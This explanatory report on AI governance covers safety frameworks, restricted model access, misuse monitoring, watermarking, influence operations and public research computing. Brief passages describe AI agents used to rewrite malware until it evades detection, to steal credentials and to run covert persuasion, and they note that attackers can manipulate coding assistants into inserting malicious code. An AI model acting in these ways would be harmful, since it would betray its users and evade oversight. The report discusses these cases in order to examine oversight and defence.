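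*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
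|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap in governance is wide, even though companies can improve governance without any scientific advance. Most frameworks don't make clear who can veto a release, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Phrases such as "may consider" leave a company free to continue after a bad result. Several companies also judge risk relative to what competitors have released, so one careless release could give the others an excuse to lower their standards.

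The scores call for some caution because Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, which may be stricter or looser than what a company does, and some of the researchers had helped develop the ideal they used for comparison. A low score means that outsiders can't easily predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word, but it doesn't show that the company's models are dangerous.

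Developers can also change their frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a revised framework that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all leading developers should do together. Many of the strictest requirements are now in the second group. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

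Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace of development. This is a real collective problem, which the Stanford group had raised in 2022. But the revision shows that a company can withdraw a promise just when keeping it becomes difficult. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some earlier revisions of company frameworks weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

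### Who gets the strongest model first?

The question became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and chose about 50 organisations to find and repair software flaws with it. Security experts had long wanted companies to disclose such dangers responsibly, and *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Schneier on Security, accepts that Anthropic was trying to do so. But it objects that one private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, on behalf of people who had no say.

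Schneier's essay also gives a practical reason to involve others. Mythos was likely to work best on widely used software, because its training data contained the most examples of that software, and the makers of that software got access. The training data contained fewer examples from medical devices, industrial controls and the systems of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing knowledge, so defenders with the same expertise need access too. The essay calls for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures (including false alarms), and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

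The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) is more sceptical of restriction. It cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, so limiting access gains little time. It argues that the money and attention spent on restriction would do more good if they went into repairing software faster, and that meanwhile a few companies gain power over everyone else. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, requests that looked like attempts to copy the model were sent to a weaker one without the user being told. Researchers protested, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

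The think tank concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for the first model of this kind, but fears that less scrupulous companies will use it as a precedent. The fear seems reasonable, since users might never have learned about a hidden switch if Anthropic hadn't disclosed the practice.

Anthropic argued that immediate release would have given attackers the model before defenders could prepare. This is a good argument against making the model public in April. Publishing it would also have been one company's decision, and much harder to reverse if attackers used the model before the repairs were ready. But Anthropic's argument justifies a delay, not the company's sole control over the list of users. An outside panel could have advised on who was missing during the eight weeks before Anthropic extended the list.

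When Anthropic announced the programme, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do such work. In October, Anthropic was still vetting the applicants itself.

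## Can misuse be seen and stopped after release?

A developer that has vetted its users still doesn't know what they will do with the model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, staff can watch requests as they arrive and close the accounts of people who break the rules. In 2022 this monitoring was the main safeguard at companies that sold language models through an API.

### How monitoring worked in 2022

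A firm that wanted to use GPT-3 in a tool for writing advertisements first had to accept OpenAI's published rules, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the planned use before the tool could go live. OpenAI then limited how much text the tool could generate and how fast, which slowed bulk spam. Classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, scored the text for hate speech, violence, harassment and other forbidden content. Employees investigated suspicious accounts and could ban them.

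OpenAI's review of applications before launch ended in November 2022, when the company stopped requiring developers to register them and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. It opened ChatGPT to the public the same month, and most ChatGPT users had no application to review.

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it also found spam promoting dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It admitted it had been slow to act on some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

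OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because it expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles like the ones earlier propagandists had written by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer texts in a pilot study, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short comments were the greater danger, because they can make misleading content look popular.

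These findings are good evidence for monitoring, because OpenAI learned things from real use that its earlier research had not predicted. But it did not publish how many requests it had checked or how many people it had wrongly banned, so outsiders can't tell whether "hundreds" was most of the abusers or a small fraction. OpenAI said it hoped to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Its regular misuse reports, which began in 2024, describe selected cases.

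### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is abusive, and that a classifier catches 99% of abusive requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
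| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged requests are abusive, or about 1%. Catching every abusive request would hardly change this proportion, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%. At the original rates, a service with 100 million requests a day would have about a million flags to review. If one person could check 500 a day, the service would need about 2,000 reviewers.

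If a second classifier is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about half of the requests that both flag will be abusive. With a third such classifier, the share rises to about 99%. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because all three can mistake a security teacher's question for an attack.

Looking at whole accounts helps more, because abusers tend to make many abusive requests. Suppose 100,000 accounts each send 100 requests, and 50 of the accounts belong to abusers, a fifth of whose requests are abusive. The overall rate is still one in 10,000, but an abuser's account gets about 21 flags and a harmless one gets about one. If staff look only at accounts with eight or more flags, they find nearly all 50 abusers and about one innocent person.

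This calculation also assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. But a crime novelist may set it off every day, and will look more suspicious the longer the company watches. Even if the mistakes were independent, a service with 500 million such accounts would wrongly single out about 4,000 people. A company that bans accounts automatically therefore needs to let people appeal to a human.

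Abusers can also spread their requests over many accounts or make each one look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI. In it, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from an honest engineer, and the developer can't connect them without keeping a record of the first.

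### Thirty days of records

Many businesses had chosen AI services because the developer offered zero data retention, meaning that it deleted each request and reply after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal duties that make it hard to let a supplier store their data.

Anthropic ended this option for its strongest models when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps requests and replies for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. It gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A filter that examines each request separately may block 299 of them and miss the one that works.

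By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the automated system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

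Customers had to trust these promises, and many did not want to or legally could not. Anthropic had expected this. In a risk report that Axios quotes, it called the rule a danger to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. OpenAI did not follow. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a system in which software looks for patterns in data that OpenAI's staff can't read. A month later Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers.

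| | 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | In the customer's own cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys |
| Who looks for patterns | Software, then approved reviewers | Software only | Software only |
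| Who investigates an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, though OpenAI learns the type and severity and can act on them |

Anthropic's system has been in public beta since November. When the software detects a threat, it creates a "safety case" for the customer's security team (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The case contains no requests or replies, so the team has to look those up in its own records. Mythos 5.2 still comes with 30-day retention by default, but customers can use the new system instead.

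The new design depends on the customer being honest, because a company planning an attack would be investigating its own alerts. That risk seems acceptable for a large regulated bank, which is more likely to have its access stolen or lose control of an AI agent than to plan an attack. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen credentials as one thing the software looks for. The design would be much weaker for an unknown start-up, so the developer still has to decide who is eligible.

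From September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. For those customers, it temporarily gave up comparing requests over time, which it had called essential three months earlier. It may have judged that well-known companies posed little risk, but commercial pressure is at least as likely an explanation.

Privacy and safety conflict less here than they first seemed to, because software can compare conversations without any employee of the developer reading them. But the developer's staff then have less evidence for judging whether an alert is false. OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing the relevant conversations, while those who want to keep them secret have to rely on the software's result.

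### What the companies' misuse reports contain

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, using Claude for most of the work, and succeeded in a few cases. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to check the account or protect themselves.

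Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes such traces for many of its cases, which are operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The most serious involved hacking and surveillance. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting calls and messages on all of the country's mobile networks.

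In another case, criminals broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Members of the same loose group used an AI key stolen from one victim to attack others for roughly three weeks, which supports watching for stolen keys. But one of the group's break-ins went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so a company that reviews stored records of flagged conversations the next day can protect only later victims.

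The reports are strong evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, but they can't show how common each kind is. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". The reports also leave out operations that nobody detected. A year with more cases could mean more abuse, better detection or a larger team of investigators.

Anthropic reports that none of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, and it credits the models' safeguards for this. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable was on sale for less than three of the nine months covered, with a 20-day suspension in the middle. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because it considered its misuse filters inadequate for them.

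The harm is often just as uncertain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. It also can't say how much the scammers would have earned without ChatGPT, since romance scams existed long before AI.

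Banning an account may not stop the person behind it. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers, where the models' developers cannot monitor how they are used.

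A refusal may still have made the campaign slower or less effective, and the user's carelessness revealed a large secret programme to OpenAI. Companies also share what they find. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya, and a research group that tracks Russian mercenaries alerted it to one in the Central African Republic. These examples are encouraging, but in both cases outsiders found the operation before Anthropic's own monitoring did.

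Companies also choose which cases to publish, and their choices can serve their interests. OpenAI's report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One group posted that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI builds data centres, so it has an interest in associating opposition to them with a foreign government. It acknowledged that the debate was legitimate and that most of the posts had attracted little or no attention. But only OpenAI had the accounts' conversations, so outsiders could check little beyond the public posts.

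### Marks hidden in the text

Anthropic says it can see an influence operation while someone is preparing it with Claude, but can't see what happens to the material afterwards. A watermark could let others recognise such material later. In text, a watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words, too small for a reader to notice.

One method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland. Before the model picks each word, the software combines a secret key with the preceding word to select a favoured set from the vocabulary. It then makes the words in that set slightly more probable. The set changes from word to word, so readers don't see the same terms again and again. (Strictly, the sets contain tokens, not whole words.)

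A person with the key can reconstruct each set and count how many words fall in it. Ordinary text will contain some by chance, so the test is

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

where T is the number of words, G is the number that fall in their favoured sets, and g is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count would normally vary in unmarked text.

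If each set contains a quarter of the vocabulary, about 50 words of a 200-word text would be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 100 favoured words has 50 more than expected, which gives z = 50/6.1, or about 8.2. Unmarked text would produce such a result less than once in a trillion times. This test is far better than ordinary AI detectors, which rely on style and sometimes label people's own writing as AI-generated.

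Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who was working at OpenAI, had described another method in a lecture in November 2022. His method gives each possible next word a secret number r between 0 and 1, computed from the key and the preceding words. The software then chooses the word with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that word. Suppose "big" has a probability of 0.7 and a secret number of 0.6, while "large" has a probability of 0.3 and a secret number of 0.9. The values are 0.48 for "big" and 0.70 for "large", so the software picks "large".

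With random secret numbers, the software would choose "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30% of the time, matching the model's probabilities. Aaronson's method therefore need not make the writing worse. But the chosen words tend to have high secret numbers, and someone with the key can detect this over a few hundred words. Both methods depend on a choice between words, so they leave little trace in a list of capital cities or a short piece of code, where there may be only one right continuation.

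Rewriting weakens the mark. In the Maryland method, a word counts reliably only if both it and the word before it survive. If someone changes half of the 200 words at random, that happens about a quarter of the time. The surplus then falls from 50 words to about 12.5 and z falls to 2.0, which unmarked text reaches about once in 50 tries. A longer text can make up for this because z grows with the square root of the length. With half its words changed, a text of about 770 words would give a z of 4, which unmarked text reaches less than once in 10,000 tries. A thorough rewrite by another model can remove nearly all of the mark.

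Propagandists already edit their texts to hide their use of AI. OpenAI found that people running two influence operations had removed the long dashes that many readers associate with ChatGPT. This left a garbled sentence in one article on a Ghanaian news site. Deleting dashes would not affect a statistical watermark, but one of these people was also using Google's Gemini and could easily have had one model rewrite the other's text.

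OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT but did not release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the watermark had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough of the text. In a company survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI also worried that people writing in a second language would suffer most from any stigma. Both reasons have some merit, but a rule that applied to every company could solve the first problem, and governments have begun to require marks on generated content.

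Google introduced its own watermarking system, SynthID, for images in 2023 and later for text, sound and video. For text, the software draws several candidate words from the model and picks one through a knockout tournament decided by secret scores. Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally in a trial with nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Google also published the text method for other developers to use. By November 2025, SynthID had marked more than 20 billion items, and people could ask Google's Gemini app whether a picture carried the mark.

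A positive result from SynthID is good evidence that a Google model or a partner's model made the item, but a negative result means little, because the item may come from a system that doesn't add the mark. Open-weight models are again the hardest case, since users can switch off the software that adds a watermark. Watermarks are therefore useful for identifying material that nobody has tried to disguise, such as pictures that people share without knowing where they came from.

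### Did automated propaganda work?

Since GPT-2, OpenAI had worried most that governments and political groups would use language models to flood the internet with propaganda. Josh Goldstein and colleagues at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford set out the argument fully in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023), after a workshop with outside experts. They expected the models to make propaganda cheaper, so that more groups would try it and more firms would sell it. They also expected more persuasive messages, text varied enough to escape detection, and new tactics such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time. They did not claim that these changes would necessarily persuade many people.

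The predictions about cost and supply have held up well. Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations, several of them run by commercial firms. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and changed their politics to suit the customer. One man in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news in fixed batches. A political group in exile had an AI agent study about 8,400 messages by a real Iranian activist and then talk to his contacts in his name, much like the personal chatbots that Goldstein and colleagues had imagined.

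Most of these operations failed to attract an audience. Both companies measure reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (material that stays in one community on one platform) to 6 (the widest impact).

| Operation | Reported by | Material made with AI | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Anthropic | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| Chinese posts about tariffs and technology | OpenAI | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
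| The French agency's news sites | Anthropic | At least 8,913 articles | 2 |
| The Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 3 |
| A campaign for a Russian alleged cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI | Articles and comments | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | 4 |

The volume of text had little to do with how many people a campaign reached. The radio operation did well because it had a real station, and its staff traded favours for airtime on the national broadcaster. OpenAI found that posts from the same AI-generated batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, and that the popularity of the account mattered more than the text. The Argentine campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional newspapers printed some of its articles. In 2022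 OpenAI had suspected that short comments were the greater danger, which was only partly right, because short comments are common but longer articles got into the news.

Monitoring may partly explain the small audiences. Anthropic says it stopped the French network early. But the sites were publishing coordinated articles by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it stopped from December onwards, so the network probably had nearly three months or more to find readers. The companies' reports are also a biased sample, because careless operators are easier to catch and a successful campaign that used a downloaded model would not appear in them.

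Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers control who sees the messages. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The prediction that models would write persuasively was correct, and may have understated how persuasive they would be.

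Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to covert propaganda in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

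One possible reason for the difference is that persuasion depends on people paying attention to an argument. Participants in an experiment agree to sit through one, but a propagandist has to find people who will, and a machine that writes a million posts doesn't increase their number. If 1% of voters had the open conversation and the effect lasted, average opinion would move by about 0.2 points. Users of a covert chatbot may have seen few of its arguments, since it waited for the subject to come up.

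A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If 30% of voters used an assistant that moved each of them by 1 point, average opinion would shift by 0.3 points, enough to decide a very close election. The company that runs the assistant could do this, as could an employee or intruder who secretly changed its instructions, but an outside propagandist using fake accounts hardly could. Usage monitoring would probably miss it because it is designed to detect misuse by customers.

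## Should public money buy computing power for researchers?

By 2022 few people outside large companies could train a large generative model or examine one closely. An outsider with an API can prompt a model but can't inspect its weights or repeat its training to find out why it behaves as it does. If only companies can do those things, everyone else has to trust what they report. Ganguli and colleagues therefore proposed, as one of five interventions, narrowing the gap in computing power between companies and universities.

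The largest AI experiments used over 300,000 times as much compute as those a decade earlier, doubling about every six and a half months. Universities' share of these experiments fell sharply over the same period. Free language models had at most 20 billion parameters, which made them too small to show some of the abilities and harms of the companies' models.

### How a national research cloud would work

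The proposed remedy was a national research cloud, a pool of computers that academics could use cheaply or for free. Ganguli and colleagues pointed to Compute Canada, which gave Canadian academics a modest amount of computing time on request and held a yearly competition for larger amounts. They also mentioned the French public supercomputer on which BigScience was training BLOOM. BigScience used 384 of its processors, under a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. A public machine could therefore produce a model of GPT-3's size, though two years after OpenAI did.

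The most detailed plan came from the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force, which the US Congress ordered in 2020. Its *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) recommended spending $2.6 billion on the NAIRR over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data, software and training, in three rounds of $750 million to keep the equipment up to date. An independent organisation would run the service for $55 million to $65 million a year, while universities, government laboratories and companies operated the machines.

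Researchers would get time in several ways:

| Type of request | Amount | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First project or class | About $1,000 worth | Staff, in under two weeks |
| Research project | More, up to a cap | Panels of experts, every three months |
| Part of a government research grant | Credits from the agency's share | The agency |
| Emergency, such as a pandemic | From a reserve of 5–10% of resources | The organisation's leaders |

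Computing time is of little use without data and people who know how to run large jobs. The plan therefore included training, technical support, and separate storage for open data and for legally protected data such as medical records. An ethics board would advise on which projects to accept. Most users would be academics, but non-profits, government researchers and some small companies would also qualify.

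### Is it still cheap compared with physics?

Ganguli and colleagues argued that governments already paid for much more expensive science. Training a model like GPT-3 cost $1 million to $10 million in 2022, whereas the Large Hadron Collider had cost $5 billion to build and the ITER fusion reactor was expected to cost $10 billion to $15 billion.

One can estimate current costs from the number of arithmetic operations, which for most language models is roughly

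C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. An H100, an NVIDIA processor widely used for AI, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, and cost about $2 an hour to rent in 2025.

| Training run | Operations | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10^22 | 15,000 | $30,000 |
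| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 3.2 × 10^23 | 220,000 | $440,000 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026 | 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million |

These figures are rough, and newer processors may do the same work for less. Some models cost much more to train. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million on training Grok 4, released in 2025.

The comparison with physics still holds for a single training run, since even $490 million is a tenth of the Large Hadron Collider's price, but it fails for a programme that tries to keep up with the leading companies. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 alone OpenAI spent about $5 billion, the price of the collider, on computing for research and development. Leading language models also fall behind within months, whereas physicists have used the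 collider since 2008.

The full NAIRR would have had about $375 million a year for resources, enough for two or three $140 million training runs if it spent the money on nothing else. But training a model like GPT-3 now costs less than many research grants. Public money can therefore pay for many experiments at the scale that was out of reach for universities in 2022, but it can't keep universities at the front of the field.

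### Four objections

A research cloud could give more people the means to build a dangerous model. Ganguli and colleagues accepted this, but replied that companies were already building more such models and that academics have much less reason to deploy theirs commercially. This reply is persuasive about products but weaker about publication, because academics gain from sharing their work, including a model's weights. The better answer is that a shared cloud's operators can review projects before they start, and that no single project is likely to get enough computing time to train a leading model.

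Critics also feared that the money would end up with the biggest technology companies. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups critical of these companies' power, argued that building the resource on commercial clouds would entrench the companies it was meant to counterbalance. Ganguli and colleagues left open whether the cloud should be public or private, and advised governments to consider the long-term effects of strengthening particular suppliers.

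By a rough calculation, public ownership is cheaper than renting when demand is steady. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $25,000, which would pay for 12,500 hours of rental at $2 an hour, or about 17 months of constant use. If servers, electricity and staff doubled the cost of owning one, buying would still be cheaper after three years, and the task force planned to use its equipment for six. Renting makes more sense for short bursts of work. Buying machines wouldn't end the dependence on NVIDIA, which would probably still receive most of the money spent on processors.

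Another objection is that cheap computing encourages researchers to choose questions that need a lot of it, whereas Bender and colleagues wanted more work on methods that need less data. The full NAIRR plan would have cost about $430 million a year. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, planned to spend $636 million on all its AI work in 2024, according to NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Without new money from Congress, the plan would have displaced much of that work.

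Researchers can also do some useful training without a national programme. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University found that researchers could reproduce a model with 1 billion parameters on four processors in 18 days. The model's makers had used 64 processors for three days, which is nearly three times as much processor time.

People trained at public expense may leave for industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Better computers might persuade a few to stay, but universities would still pay less than companies. Ganguli and colleagues had said that universities and governments would also need money to hire and keep engineers. NAIRR's plan covered support staff but couldn't change professors'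 salaries.

### What the United States built

NSF launched a pilot in January 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the pilot's first six computing resources together equalled about 5,000 H100 chips. Meta and Microsoft were each thought to have bought more than 150,000. If all the pilot's machines had run at full capacity, which never happens in practice, they could have trained GPT-4 in 64 days, but they had to serve many projects at once.

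A government supercomputer called Summit supplied 87.5% of that capacity, and the Department of Energy retired it in November 2024. The other five resources equalled about 600 H100s and would have needed about a year and a half to train GPT-4. The pilot has since gained other computers and donated computing time. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had donated a million H100 hours, which would be enough to train GPT-3 four times but is less than 2% of what a training run of 10^26 operations needs.

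The pilot relied heavily on company donations. NSF lists $30 million of support from NVIDIA and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million of credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society, and Anthropic gave ten climate researchers access to Claude. These donations let the pilot run without a large budget, but they also let companies train future customers on their products.

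They could compromise independence too. According to a presentation by the NAIRR Pilot, at least two reviewers assess each proposal, and a committee that includes every supplier matches the successful ones to resources. Researchers who ask only for government-funded resources can hide their proposals from the companies. This sensible protection doesn't help researchers who need a company's model to study its faults.

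NSF reported that the pilot had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one team that is training a model to identify crop pests and another that is planning treatment for cervical cancer. In a third project, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output looked normal. This third project is the kind of independent check that Ganguli and colleagues wanted, but NAIRR also exists to speed up science, train workers and help American companies compete.

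In September NSF began to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the service's operations centre for $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force thought was needed to run the service. The award covers coordination and support but not hardware or research, according to GrantExec's summary of the call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A separate $100 million programme will at first support ten regional computing hubs (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

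Congress has been more willing to support the idea than to fund it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law. The full House had not voted on it by early September, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January.

The president's budget request for 2027 would cut NSF's budget by 54%, to $4 billion, according to the physics organisation AIP. Congress rejected a similar cut the year before, and a House subcommittee has proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The president's request also includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to R&D World. Those machines may help some academics, but they serve the Department of Energy's priorities first.

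### Britain, Europe and the size of the gap

Britain has concentrated its money in fewer places. Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA chips. In 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of planned computing projects, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource, the national network that includes Isambard-AI. But the following year it promised to expand the network twentyfold by 2030.

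The European Union has built larger shared machines. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 chips of the type used in Isambard-AI, though climate scientists and physicists also use it. By late 2025 the EU had also chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which offer researchers and young companies time on public supercomputers and help using them.

xAI had about 200,000 chips in one data centre by then, more than eight times as many as JUPITER. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public programmes have given academics far more than they had in 2022, but companies have grown faster.

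### Is there a cheaper way to check the models?

Much independent research requires access to a model but not the means to train one. Testing all 30 models for HELM, for example, cost far less than training one model of GPT-3's size would today. Buying access is the cheaper way to measure how a commercial model behaves, if its developer allows the research.

Open weights have reduced the need for public training runs. Researchers can look inside a model they have downloaded, but few can afford the processors to run the largest ones. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which NSF funded with $9 million, is a good compromise. It hosts large open models and lets researchers experiment remotely on the models' internal computations, so hundreds of teams can share the hardware.

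Weights alone don't reveal how a model came to behave as it does. To find out whether removing certain texts prevents a dangerous ability, researchers have to train one model with the texts and another without them. *Deep Ignorance* did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Training a model of that size costs tens of thousands of dollars. Public computing seems most valuable for experiments like this, because one is cheap but few academics can afford dozens.

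Governments can also pay for a model that anyone may study. NSF and NVIDIA are giving the non-profit Allen Institute for AI $152 million to develop fully open models for science, with NSF contributing $75 million. That is about the price of one 10^26-operation training run, but many laboratories can use the results, including the training data, which companies rarely publish.

Publicly funded computing power does not let outsiders examine the internals of the strongest commercial models. Open models trail these by months, and findings about one model may not apply to another trained differently. Even with a public computer as large as xAI's, outsiders could study Anthropic's weights or OpenAI's training data only if the companies agreed or the law required it.

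## What should governments require?

Governments can order developers to do things they would not agree to voluntarily, such as hand over documents, admit inspectors, report accidents or withhold a model, and can fine them for refusing. In early 2022 no country had a law in force written for large generative models, and people disagreed about how much of this power governments should use.

### Four kinds of measure

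| Measure | How it would work | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards that later become law | Companies try out good practices, and legislators then make the successful ones compulsory | Experts to write the standards and a legislature willing to act |
| State monitoring | Officials track what AI systems can do and how people use them | Technical staff, computers and a steady budget |
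| Audits | An outsider checks a model or developer against a standard | Access, independence and a standard to check against |
| Duties on developers | The makers of general-purpose models must test, document and report | A definition of who is covered, a regulator and penalties |

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that AI changed too fast for ordinary lawmaking and that governments knew too little about it to act early. They proposed a monitoring office that could follow research progress and test systems already in use, and suggested beginning with small pilot projects. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues.

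The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already shown that government monitoring could work for face recognition. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms and found that many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Companies submitted their software voluntarily, so the institute needed expertise more than legal power. Monitoring is harder when a developer keeps its strongest model private, because officials need either the developer's permission or a law that gives them access.

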